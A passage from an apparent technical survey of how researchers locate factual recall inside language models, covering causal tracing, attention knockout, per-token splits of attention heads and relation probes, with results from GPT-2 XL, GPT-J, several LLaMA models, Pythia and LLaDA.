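Rewording a prompt can move the peak. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three prompts. The peak was in layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" and layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". The first two prompts begin with the same words, so the causal mask ensures that the clean states at "Eiffel Tower" are identical in both. If the peaks were at the subject, the model cannot have recalled the fact four layers later in one prompt than in the other. The difference must come from how later tokens use the subject's states, or from the random noise. This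 is only one fact, but it is a reason to trust the broad region of a peak more than the exact layer.

### Layers that act together

Restoring several layers at once can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* restored MLP outputs at the last subject token one layer at a time and added up the effects, then restored the same layers together. The peak effect of restoring them together was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers in a window may jointly carry out a step that none of them can complete alone, or restoring them together may keep noisy information from getting back in between them.

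*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* gives a more extreme example from LLaDA-8B, which is a diffusion model trained from scratch, not a version of LLaMA. Because LLaDA's training already uses a mask token, the experiment could hide the subject with that token instead of adding noise. It then restored outputs at the subject tokens. The table shows the share of the lost probability that this recovered.

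| Restored at the subject tokens | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Any single MLP layer | about 0.03 or less |
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP layers 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLP layers 1 to 8 | 0.943 |

Restoring the eight MLP layers together recovers 0.781, although their separate effects add up to 0.24 at most. A researcher who tested only single layers would miss this joint effect and conclude that attention in layer 0 was the only important component. Restoring that attention layer alone recovers 0.238, and restoring it with the eight MLP layers recovers 0.943. This is slightly less than the sum of 0.238 and 0.781, so the two effects overlap a little.

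Sliding windows can also mislead by producing separate peaks for layers that belong to the same route. In LLaDA, a window of ten layers produced two peaks, in layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25. To test how they were related, the researchers restored one group of layers while blocking the other by holding it at its corrupted values. Restoring the late layers worked equally well with the early ones blocked. Restoring the early layers recovered 0.946 on its own, but only 0.019 with the late ones blocked. The late layers evidently pass on what the early layers have produced. Restoring a state anywhere along this route brings the answer back, so a strong effect can occur where information passes through as well as where the model first retrieved it.

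The layers identified in LLaDA can't be used to predict which layers matter in LLaMA. In LLaDA, the subject can attend to words that come after it, and attention in layer 0 mostly does this. When the researchers let the subject tokens attend only to the relation in this layer, 84% of the layer's effect remained. In a LLaMA model, the mask prevents the subject from attending to a relation that follows it. The researchers repeated the experiment with similar results in Dream-7B, which was initialized from the parameters of Qwen2.5 but, like LLaDA, uses attention in both directions.

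The problem of choosing which layers to restore together does carry over. Choe and colleagues' restoration results for LLaMA and Qwen compare attention with MLP layers, but do not test combinations of the two. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for a small set of components with the largest combined effect, and ordinary tracing is the special case where the set has one component. Running this search on Qwen could show whether early attention and early MLP layers are alternative routes to the answer or two steps of the same route.

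## Blocking attention from the answer position

Causal tracing can show that restoring a state can bring the answer back, but not when the answer position uses that state or whether it does so directly. Attention knockout tests this connection by leaving the prompt unchanged, blocking one position from attending to another in a range of layers, and measuring how far the answer's probability falls. Geva and colleagues proposed the method in their study of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, modelling it on genetics, where researchers disable a gene to learn what it does.

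### What a knockout changes

Before the softmax, a head has a raw score s(i,j) for how well the query at position i matches the key at position j. The causal mask sets this score to minus infinity for every later position. A knockout does the same for chosen pairs of positions:

s(i,j) = −∞ in every head of the chosen layers

The softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of zero, so position i copies nothing from j. The other weights must still sum to one, so each grows by a factor of 1/(1 − A(i,j)). For example, if a head at "by" gives "Music" a weight of 0.5, "owned" 0.3 and "by" itself 0.2, blocking "Music" raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

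With this rescaling included, the head's output changes by

A(i,j) / (1 − A(i,j)) · (head(i) − v(j))

where head(i) is the output before the knockout. The saliency score estimates a simpler removal, which subtracts A(i,j)·v(j) and leaves the other weights alone. If the other positions supply the same information as j, as in the example from Edin and colleagues, head(i) equals v(j) and the knockout changes nothing. The fraction in front also grows quickly with the weight. It is 0.25 for a weight of 0.2 but 9 for a weight of 0.9. A head that gave one token 90% of its attention must now spread all of it over tokens it had almost ignored, and its output may be unlike anything it normally produces.

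A knockout also makes the whole change at once, so unlike a saliency score, its result shows whether the effect is positive or negative and does not shrink just because the model is confident. In LLaMA-3 8B, blocking attention to two subject tokens over six layers removes 384 attention weights in a single run, and the result includes any interactions among them.

Geva and colleagues report the relative change in the answer's probability:

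(P(blocked) − P(normal)) / P(normal)

A fall from 50% to 20% is therefore a loss of 60%.

### Subject and relation in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues used 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J completed correctly. They blocked the answer position from attending to the subject tokens in a window of nine of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and five of GPT-J's 28, then moved the window through the network. In separate runs, they blocked the answer position's attention to the non-subject tokens, which they treat as the relation, and to itself.

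Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the non-subject tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this drop peaked in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that the answer position takes in the relation first and the subject later. Their gradient analysis of the Beats Music prompt showed a similar order, as did the averages over the dataset, where the subject tokens stayed relevant until about two-thirds of the way up the model.

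Word order could have produced this result, so prompts that begin with the subject were separated from prompts where it comes later. Subject information reached the answer position in the same layers in both groups. But when the subject came later, blocking attention to the non-subject tokens did more damage, and the damage was spread over all layers.

They trace this difference to the first token of the prompt, because blocking it tends to hurt the prediction whatever the token is. When they left the first token unblocked, the largest loss from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the loss from blocking the non-subject tokens shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Both peaks still appeared in the same order.

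The first token probably doesn't supply the answer, because when the answer position could attend only to that token, the attention output there never favoured the correct word in either model. The formula above suggests another explanation. If many heads give most of their attention to the first token, blocking it shifts that attention to tokens that normally receive little. The 40% figure is therefore a better estimate of the subject's contribution, although that experiment leaves a one-token subject at the start of a prompt unblocked. This problem is smaller in LLaMA models because the tokenizer normally puts a special marker before the first word.

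Within the subject, the last token matters most. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues blocked attention to all subject tokens except one. The model usually kept its prediction when the unblocked token was the last one. When a different subject token was left unblocked, the prediction typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability.

### The three-step account

The knockouts give the order in which the answer position reads the prompt. To find out what it reads, Geva and colleagues examined the states and attention outputs themselves, and arrived at three steps:

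1. Subject enrichment: early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the state at its last token.
2. Relation propagation: the answer position takes in the relation.
3. Attribute extraction: attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick the right fact out of the subject's state.

In the Beats Music example, the state at "Music" would come to contain "Apple" among many other associations. The answer position would receive information from "owned by" that the answer should be an owner, and an attention head in a later layer would then copy "Apple" to that position.

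The evidence for enrichment comes from a measure called the attributes rate. For each subject, Geva and colleagues retrieved up to 100 Wikipedia paragraphs, kept those that mentioned the subject, and removed common words and very short tokens. This left about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL. They then projected the state at a position onto the vocabulary and counted how many of its 50 highest-scoring tokens were in that set. A random vocabulary token would have about a 2% chance of being in the set.

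At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It stayed much lower at the first subject token, at the token after the subject and at the answer position. For the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL, the rate was only 4.1%, so most of these associations come from later processing. Setting the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive early layers cut the rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while setting the attention outputs to zero cut it by less than 30%. Choe and colleagues adapted this test to compare LLaMA and Qwen.

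The attributes rate counts associations, which are not always facts. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens in layer 25 of GPT-2 XL included "Jr" and "era". By layer 35 they included "NHL" and "Rangers", but also "Leafs" and "Islanders", teams he never played for. The state evidently contained much general information about hockey.

To study extraction, Geva and colleagues projected the attention output at the answer position onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the word the model predicted. The two matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP outputs at the same position. In the subject's state, the extracted word ranked only about 1,000th on average in GPT-2 XL, so attention does more than copy the strongest association.

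Combining this measure with knockouts tests which positions the extraction depends on. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the subject lowered the rate from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking the non-subject tokens lowered it to 31.5%. Some of the remaining extractions may be answers that a model can guess from the relation alone, such as a common language. When the answer position could attend only to the last subject token and itself, the rate was 44.4%, about two-thirds of normal. In GPT-J it was 34.8%, less than half of that model's normal rate, so the two positions central to the account are far from sufficient there.

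The attention heads may also hold some of the knowledge. Geva and colleagues found a head whose parameters link a subject token to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple", in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. Their method only approximates what the head does, because it applies the head to plain token embeddings instead of the states the head receives in the model.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a version of this account as the standard picture of recall. It also lists refinements based on evidence that the contributions of several mechanisms are added together to produce an answer, and that a small set of attention heads carries information about the task.

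### Results from LLaMA models

Later experiments on LLaMA models use related methods, but they remove different things and measure different outcomes, so their layer numbers are not directly comparable.

| Model | What the researchers removed | Extent of each removal | What they measured | Layers with the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | Attention from the answer position to subject or relation tokens | 6 layers | Probability of the answer | 10–20 of 28 |
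| LLaMA-3 8B Instruct | Attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens | All layers | Logits from MLP outputs | Middle to late |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Important heads, or one MLP layer | 10 heads, or 1 layer | Probability of the next word | MLP layer 20 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B Instruct | MLP outputs | 7 layers | Log-probability of the answer | 12–18 |

The closest repetition of the original experiment is in *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), which used 2,862 facts in six languages to study why LLaMA-3.2 3B recalls facts less reliably in other languages than in English. Geva and colleagues had counted every non-subject token as part of the relation, but Lu and colleagues picked out only the informative words by hand, such as "religion" and "practiced" in "The main religion practiced in United States is". A loss from blocking attention to these words is much better evidence that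 the model needs the relation, because the blocked tokens no longer include "the" or the start of the prompt.

Lu and colleagues found that blocking either the subject or the relation caused large losses in layers 10 to 20, about a third to two-thirds of the way up the model. The pattern was very similar for English and non-English prompts. Because the subject and relation share the same range, this result gives less support to the idea that the relation arrives clearly before the subject.

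Their projections of the answer position also suggest that the model begins extracting some answers while it is still taking in other relations. At layer 16, a word for the relation was the top token in 43.3% of English prompts and 32.65% of non-English ones. The correct English answer began to appear at layer 15 and appeared most often at layer 21. A state can contain the relation without making its name the top token, so the relation is probably present more often than these percentages indicate.

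Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen the relation step. They averaged the last-token states over prompts that included five worked examples, and added the resulting vector at layer 3 when the model processed prompts without examples. For non-English prompts, this made both the relation word and the correct English answer appear more often. The result fits the idea that the model needs the relation before it can produce the answer. But the vector comes from whole prompts about many kinds of fact, so it may help the model in other ways too.

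Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied questions with several correct answers, such as "List three cities from China". They used LLaMA-3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct and analysed only lists in which all three answers were right. For LLaMA, that left 122 countries, 261 musical artists and 1,285 actors. They set the attention weights from the last token to the subject to zero in every head and layer. Then they projected each MLP output at the last token onto the vocabulary, with and without the knockout, and took the difference:

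logit from the normal MLP output − logit from the MLP output after the knockout

A positive difference for "Shanghai" means that the MLP layer uses information from "China" to make "Shanghai" more likely. From the middle layers onwards, the differences were positive for all three answers. But the attention outputs in the middle layers mainly promoted the subject, and promoted the answers only slightly. Yan and Jia conclude that attention carries the subject to the last token and that MLP layers at that position use it to promote the answers. These results are averages over both models and all three datasets, but for cities, attention promoted the answers more clearly.

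This differs from the GPT-2 XL account, in which attention usually carries the answer itself to the last token. The two studies also used different models, questions and tests. Geva and colleagues checked whether the answer was the top token of any attention output. Yan and Jia compared logit sizes, which can favour an MLP layer that only amplifies an answer already present, and they acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate recall from amplification. Still, in LLaMA-3 8B the subject's name may reach the last token in a form that later MLP layers have to turn into an answer.

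Blocking attention to earlier answers in the list showed that they have two opposite effects. MLP layers use them to promote new answers, but in the last few layers they also cause the model to suppress answers it has already given. A single score for these tokens' contribution could therefore be near zero even though the model uses them heavily.

Longer answers raise a further problem, because the model may recall a fact several sentences before it answers. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions*, worked backwards from the final word. They used activation patching to find the five heads with the largest direct effect on that word, selected the two earlier tokens to which those heads attended most, and repeated the process from those tokens. In one example, the model is asked whether Harry Potter can book a flight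 on Asiana Airlines, and it writes out its reasoning before answering "no". The path ran from "no" to "cannot", then to "Thus", "fictional" and "Harry Potter".

Wang and colleagues use patching, not attention knockout, to show that a head matters. They then use attention weights to identify the head's source, but a token can receive much attention without supplying anything useful. They also keep only two tokens per step, which guarantees a simple path, and they acknowledge that they may have missed weaker flows.

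They tested the components they found by removing them. Most of their detailed results are for Gemma 2 9B, but they report the same three phases in LLaMA-2 7B. Removing the ten most important heads lowered the probability of the predicted words by 30% to 60%, while removing ten random heads lowered it by no more than 2%. In LLaMA-2 7B, removing MLP layer 20 alone cut the probability of the recalled attribute, such as "fictional", by 52%. Their projections suggest that attention in layers 19 to 25 retrieves several candidate attributes and MLP layers 19 to 22 select one, which places their account between the other two.

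The range of layers 12 to 18 in LLaMA-3.1 8B Instruct comes from Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, who wanted a signal that warns of factual errors while a model is writing. They set the outputs of seven consecutive MLP layers to zero and calculated

Δ = log P(normal) − log P(without these MLP layers)

for the answer to trivia questions that the model could answer. Qwen2.5 7B also had its highest score in layers 12 to 18, although its effects were more spread out, while the highest score for Mistral 7B was in layers 20 to 26.

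The search covered only five ranges of layers: 8–14, 12–18, 16–22, 20–26 and 24–30. Ryu and colleagues left out the first eight layers because they expected general language processing there. The search therefore could not have identified the early MLP layers at the subject, where causal tracing finds its strongest effects in LLaMA models. Wang and colleagues place subject enrichment in LLaMA-2 7B in MLP layers 6 to 8, mostly outside this search. The result for LLaMA-3.1 8B identifies the most important of five middle and late ranges, but not the token at which those layers have their effect.

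The damage was also very large. In the comparison of components, removing MLP outputs gave an average Δ of 9.59, which corresponds to dividing the answer's probability by about 15,000. Removing attention outputs gave 3.86, and removing both gave 8.44, less than removing MLP outputs alone, so the two effects are not additive. The model still predicted words such as "the" and "of" almost as well as before, but these words are also much easier to predict.

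The traces by Venhoff and colleagues are consistent with early layers processing the subject and later layers reading the result at the last token. In all five language models, including three LLaMA models, they found a second site at the last token in the middle and late layers. When their LLaVA models had to recognise a subject from a picture, only this late site was active. Late reading is evidently not enough if the early layers have not prepared the subject.

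### Information that takes another route

Information about the subject can still reach the answer position after one connection is blocked. Suppose "owned" attends to "Beats Music" in layer 5, and "by" attends to "owned" in layer 20. If a researcher blocks "by" from attending to the subject in layers 15 to 23, information about the subject still reaches "by", the answer position, through "owned". Before layer 15, "by" may also have received this information directly from the subject. Geva and colleagues call this leakage, and block attention in several layers at once to reduce it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) blocks attention in the last two layers of a small model for the same reason.

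A wider window makes it harder for the answer position to read the subject directly just before or after the blocked layers, but information about the subject can still reach that position through "owned". Even Yan and Jia's knockout, which covers every layer, doesn't block such indirect routes.

There is evidence that LLaMA models use these detours. In LLaMA-2 7B, Wang and colleagues found that attention in layers 20 to 26 carries facts about the subject to the end of the question, where later tokens can attend to them. Choe and colleagues found that the effect of restoring a state grew at the token directly after a one-token subject. Detours matter even more when the model must first turn a description into an entity, since this may happen at an intermediate position.

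Leakage usually makes the subject appear less important than it is, so a small loss is weak evidence that the model does not need the subject. A large loss still shows that the blocked connection mattered. Leakage also affects the relation results, because in a prompt that begins with the subject, blocking "is owned" removes both the relation and any subject information those tokens have picked up. Geva and colleagues' prompts with the subject later help separate the two, because tokens before the subject cannot contain information about it.

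One way to measure leakage is to block more routes and compare the results. *Back to the Question* (2026) does this for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can be distracted by irrelevant images. In layers 9 to 17, it first blocks attention between the distracting images and the text only, then between those images and every group of tokens, and checks whether both knockouts correct the same mistakes. For factual recall, a researcher could first block only the answer position from attending to the subject, then block every position after the subject from attending to it. The additional loss would show how much recall depends on subject information that reaches the answer position through other tokens.

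### Window size and controls

The wider the window, the less precisely a knockout can locate a flow. Suppose that information moves from the subject to the answer position only in layer 20. With a window of nine layers, every window centred on layers 16 to 24 includes layer 20, so the plot shows a loss at all nine. Geva and colleagues' windows cover about 19% of the layers in GPT-2 XL and 18% in GPT-J, and Lu and colleagues' window covers 21% in LLaMA-3.2 3B. The range of "layers 10 to 20" in LLaMA-3.2 3B may therefore be several layers wider than the flow itself.

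Narrow windows can miss an effect. Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers and found the same two peaks, except that blocking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 XL made no significant difference. They suggest that several layers process the relation. Alternatively, neighbouring layers might supply what the blocked one would have read, and a single-layer test cannot distinguish these explanations. Wider windows always did more damage, partly because they disturb the whole computation more.

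Self-repair can affect attention knockouts too. When Yan and Jia blocked the last token from attending to itself, the late MLP layers at that position raised the answers' logits more than usual, which would hide part of the knockout's effect.

Blocking any connection changes the model's computation, so a drop in performance should be compared with the drop from blocking other connections. Khan and colleagues, for example, blocked ten kinds of connection in the same four-layer windows. For a factual question, a good control would block the same number of irrelevant tokens that together receive about as much attention as the subject. The attention should match because the size of the disturbance depends on A/(1 − A), where A is the share of attention that the blocked tokens received.

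### Why a needed route does not reveal its content

When blocking the subject in the upper layers lowers the probability of "Apple", the prediction evidently depended on information from "Beats Music" in those layers. That information could be "Apple" itself, which early MLP layers had already added to the subject's state, as in the three-step account. It could also be the identity of Beats Music, which MLP layers at the answer position then use to recall its owner, as Yan and Jia's results suggest. The probability would drop in the same way in either case, so blocking cannot distinguish them. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which applies the method to a family of models without attention, notes this limitation. It adds that a knockout can miss a diffuse flow, in which no single connection is critical.

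Distinguishing the two possibilities requires changing what a position contains while leaving the connection open. Geva and colleagues did this in GPT-2 XL by giving later attention layers the subject's state from an earlier layer, before enrichment was complete. The extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Doing the same with the non-subject tokens had a weaker effect, so their states seem to be ready at much earlier layers.

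This is better evidence for enrichment than the knockouts, but it also has a weakness. Heads in layer 30 normally read states from layer 29, and they may fail on a state from layer 5 even if it identifies the subject. An early state may also lack a complete representation of the name, since the model first has to combine "Beats" and "Music". A stronger test would be to copy the subject's late state into a prompt about another company and check whether the model then names Apple as the owner. If it did, that would show that the state is enough to produce "Apple", but not whether the state contained the owner or only the company's identity. To find that out, the researcher would still have to disable the MLP layers at the answer position.

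## Splitting an attention head's output by source token

An attention head's output is a sum with one term for each source token, so researchers can calculate how much the term for "Music" adds to the logit of "Apple" without changing the model's computation. This shows more directly what the answer position receives from the subject than an attention knockout, which can show only that the position depends on the subject.

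### From a source token to a logit

At source position j, head h computes a value vector v_h(j), which has 128 numbers in LLaMA-2 7B. The head's output matrix W_h turns it into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of the residual stream. The head's contribution from position j to the answer position t is

c_h(t,j) = A_h(t,j) · v_h(j) · W_h

Adding these vectors over all positions up to t gives the head's output, and adding the outputs of all heads gives the layer's attention output. This split is exact because it uses the attention weights and value vectors the model computed in that run.

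Direct logit attribution then measures how far such a vector points towards the answer. To calculate the answer's logit, the model divides the final state by its scale S (its root mean square) and takes the dot product with a vector u that belongs to the answer token. Here u also includes the fixed factors by which LLaMA multiplies each number after rescaling. If S keeps its value from the run, the direct contribution of token j through head h is

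c_h(t,j) · u / S

Suppose that states have only two numbers, that S is 1 and that u for "Apple" is (1, 0.5). A head at "by" attends to three tokens:

| Source token | Attention weight | Vector after the output matrix | Weighted vector | Contribution to "Apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| "Music" | 0.15 | (4, 2) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.75 |
| "owned" | 0.05 | (2, −4) | (0.1, −0.2) | 0 |

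The start marker gets 80% of the attention but supplies less than a tenth of the 0.83 total, while "Music" supplies 90% of it. The vector from "owned" adds nothing to "Apple" because it is at a right angle to u. That vector isn't zero, however, so it could still affect other words or be useful to a later layer.

Unlike a saliency score, this contribution is signed and can be computed without a gradient, but it measures only the head's direct effect on the logits.

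### Heads that add up to an answer

*Summing Up the Facts* applied this method to 106 prompts, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", covering ten relations. The main model was Pythia-2.8B, a decoder-only transformer outside the LLaMA family. For each relation, the researchers averaged each head's direct contribution to the correct answer, separately for the subject tokens and the relation tokens. They called a head a subject head if the subject's contribution was more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

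Subject heads promote facts about the subject even when those facts don't answer the prompt. For example, one promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promote many possible answers, such as a range of sports, regardless of who the athlete is. Swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes did not reduce performance on average.

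Mixed heads draw on both subject and relation tokens. For a prompt about which country the Colosseum is in, one head in layer 23 added 0.960 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject tokens and 0.304 from the relation tokens. The MLP layers at the answer position behaved more like relation heads, promoting many answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one.

The correct answer ranks highest because both the subject and the relation support it. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the three highest-ranked words among those the researchers checked were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris". "Belgium" fits only the relation, "Paris" fits only the tower, and "France" fits both.

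To illustrate why adding works, the paper describes a model that recognises multiples of 6. One part adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only when both conditions hold, although neither part alone can recognise a multiple of 6.

In Pythia-2.8B, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower that logit. Removing any group's direct path to the logits raised the loss, but by very different amounts. Removing that path for the relation heads raised it by 710% for the country of a landmark, but by only 11% for the main nutrient in a food.

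In Pythia-2.8B, the relation mostly adds candidate answers of its own, whereas in the three-step account, attention heads use the relation to pick the right fact out of the subject's state. The researchers found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject varied with the relation in a way they could interpret, and all of these dealt with countries.

The choice of facts may partly explain the difference. The dataset consists mainly of facts about categories such as sports, countries and cities, where the relation alone narrows the answer to a short list of common words. A relation such as "mother of" doesn't narrow the answer this much, so a model would have to rely more on the subject. The researchers found the same three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, though they call the boundaries between the types somewhat arbitrary.

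They also suggest that subject heads help explain the reversal curse, because training can strengthen a head's link from a name to an answer without creating one from the answer back to the name. They describe the evidence for this as indirect.

### Subject information at the relation tokens

The split assigns each contribution to a token position, but the state at that position can contain information from earlier words. In Pythia-6.9B, one head read almost entirely from the relation tokens, yet promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every athlete, so its earlier preference must have come from subject information stored at the relation tokens.

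A similar test on six mixed heads in Pythia-2.8B gave less consistent results. The researchers stopped every relation token except the last from attending to the subject, then checked how highly the correct answer ranked in the relation's contribution. Its rank got worse in 11 of 18 cases, improved in three and stayed the same in four. The reported average drop of 167 places comes almost entirely from one case where the answer already ranked below 22,000th before the blocking.

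The researchers consider the split reasonable for their short prompts but warn that it may mislead in longer ones, where models can store information at many intermediate positions. Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice questions are longer and have many such positions in their option texts and line breaks.

### What LLaMA heads copy from the subject

Yan and Jia used the same split on their lists of cities, songs and films. They added up the contributions of all the subject's tokens through all heads in a layer, then projected the sum onto the vocabulary. They call this method Token Lens.

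Token Lens showed that attention in the middle layers promoted the subject's name by reading the subject tokens. Attention also promoted the answers by reading those tokens, but less strongly and mostly around layer 25. From about layer 28, attention to the subject tokens suppressed the subject's name, which makes sense because the name is not a correct answer when the model is asked, for example, to list cities in China.

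In direct logit attribution, "China" contributes little to the logit for "Shanghai", because the method credits the MLP layers with the increase that Yan and Jia traced back to "China" using knockouts. A low direct contribution from a name or a description is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use it.

Another approach is to measure only the length of the copied vector, not its direction. This also captures information that later layers have yet to turn into an answer. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, did this for Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B. For a question about a basketball player's year of birth, they measured the vector from each token of the player's name, kept the largest value, and added these values up over all layers. The model was right more often when the total was larger. They also trained a simple classifier on attention to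 such names and other conditions in a question. Across ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts, it predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence.

But the vector can also be long when the answer is wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the subject's contribution in LLaMA-3 8B and found long vectors in the middle layers both for correct answers and for false answers that the model associates with the subject. The vectors were shorter only for false answers that depended little on the subject. Length seems to indicate how much the model draws on the subject, not whether it recalled the right fact.

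### Routes through Llama 2

These studies measure only what reaches the answer position directly. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, used the same split to trace information back through the whole network. They treat the model as a graph in which each node is the state at one position, before or after an attention or MLP layer, and each edge is a vector added to form that state. An attention layer contributes one edge for each pair of head and source token. The state from before the layer is also an edge.

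To measure an edge's importance, they compare its vector z with the sum y of all vectors entering the node:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. An edge's importance is its vector's proximity divided by the total proximity of all incoming vectors. For example, suppose the vectors (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, −1) enter a node. Their sum is (4, 2), and their proximities are 4, 3 and 0, so their importances are 57%, 43% and 0%. The last vector changes the state, but its importance is zero because it points away from the sum.

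The algorithm starts with the final state at the answer position, keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold τ, and repeats this at the nodes those edges come from. Ferrando and Voita used thresholds of 0.03 and 0.04 for GPT-2 Small and 0.01 for Llama 2 7B. A lower threshold keeps more edges and so gives a larger graph.

The method needs only one forward pass, which makes it much faster than patching. On 50 prompts where GPT-2 Small had to identify a name in a sentence, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes reported for an automated patching method. It needs no contrasting prompt, so it also works on any text.

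Ferrando and Voita used this split to analyze Llama 2 7B on 1,000 ordinary web sentences. Some heads that were among the most important in their layer mainly copied information from the previous token. In the lower layers, other important heads copied information from the earlier pieces of a word to its later pieces, which could help the model combine the pieces of a rare name. They also found heads that mattered mainly for code, addition or text in languages other than English. None of these experiments tested factual questions separately, so they do not show which heads recall facts.

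High importance means that a vector resembles the state it enters, not that it raises the answer's logit, so the graph also includes components that are active in almost any text. Ferrando and Voita can remove many of these by comparing the graph with one from a similar prompt that does not require the task.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the components behind a behaviour, tested the routes in Llama-3.1 8B. It kept the highest-scoring edges and replaced everything else with activations from a contrasting prompt. For graphs of several sizes, it then measured how far the logit difference between the two prompts' answers was from the full model's. In the table, 0 is a perfect score.

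| Task | Random edges | Information flow routes | Gradient estimates averaged along a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a name in a sentence | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Simple multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Easier science questions | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

The routes did better than random edges on three of the five tasks but much worse than the gradient estimates on all five. The comparison probably disadvantages the routes, because the test is meant to find what distinguishes two prompts, while the routes include everything that shapes the states. Even so, showing that the answer depends on a route in such a graph requires an intervention.

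### Reading the relation with a probe

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* examines which contributions reveal the relation between two entities. The researchers gave three LLaMA-3 models and one Qwen3 model a passage with two names blanked out and had each model rewrite it with the names filled in. In one example, the model has written "She is the wife of Bollywood actor, Jackie Shroff and mother of" and is about to write "Tiger Shroff". At this position, a probe (a linear classifier) was used to identify the relation, here "child".

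The table shows the probe's accuracy in LLaMA-3.1 8B. The probe was trained to distinguish five relations, with five examples of each, so guessing would score 20%.

| What the probe read | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Each head's contribution, from all tokens | 91.09 |
| The full attention state, not split by head | 86.79 |
| Each head's contribution, from the subject's last token only | 64.59 |
| The same, added over all heads | 59.85 |

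The other three models gave similar results, with 89.66% to 91.06% for all tokens and 64.96% to 65.29% for the subject's last token.

Much of the gap is expected, because words such as "mother of" state the relation, and a probe that reads only from "Shroff" can't use them. The probe never has to predict "Tiger Shroff", so the result doesn't show that the subject contributes little to recalling that name. More surprisingly, the subject's last token alone still gives an accuracy of about 65%. The type of entity may hint at the relation, as a bridge does for "crosses". The state at "Shroff" may also contain information about the relation from the blanked-out passage, which came earlier in the prompt.

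To find out which words the probe relied on, the researchers introduced TokenScore. For each number the probe reads, they take its weight for the predicted relation and subtract an average of its weights for the other relations, in which likelier relations count more. They multiply this difference by the part of the number that came from a given token, then add up the results:

TokenScore(j) = Σ_m ΔW_m · c_m(t,j)

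The index m runs over the probe's input numbers, ΔW_m is the difference in weights, and c_m(t,j) is the part of number m that token j supplies. If ΔW_m is 2 and "mother" contributes 0.3 to number m, this adds 0.6 to the score for "mother". A token with a negative score counts against the predicted relation.

In a sentence about a bridge over a river, both "crosses" and "bridge" scored highly for the relation "crosses". The high score for "bridge" could mean that the probe had merely learned which words tend to accompany the relation. The researchers tested for this on a harder task with 16 relations. In LLaMA-3.1 8B, the correlation between TokenScore and how typical a word was of the predicted relation averaged only 0.095. Only 5.3% of errors met the criteria for a strong match between TokenScore and typicality. But these criteria were strict, and 47.5% of the positive TokenScore fell on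 typical words, so such words may well have contributed to more of the errors.

The researchers point out that TokenScore explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation. In direct logit attribution, the vector u comes from the model, which uses it to produce the answer. The probe's weights come from separate training and may pick out information the model doesn't use. To show that the model uses this information, a researcher would have to alter it and check whether the model's answer changes.

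### When the scale or later layers change

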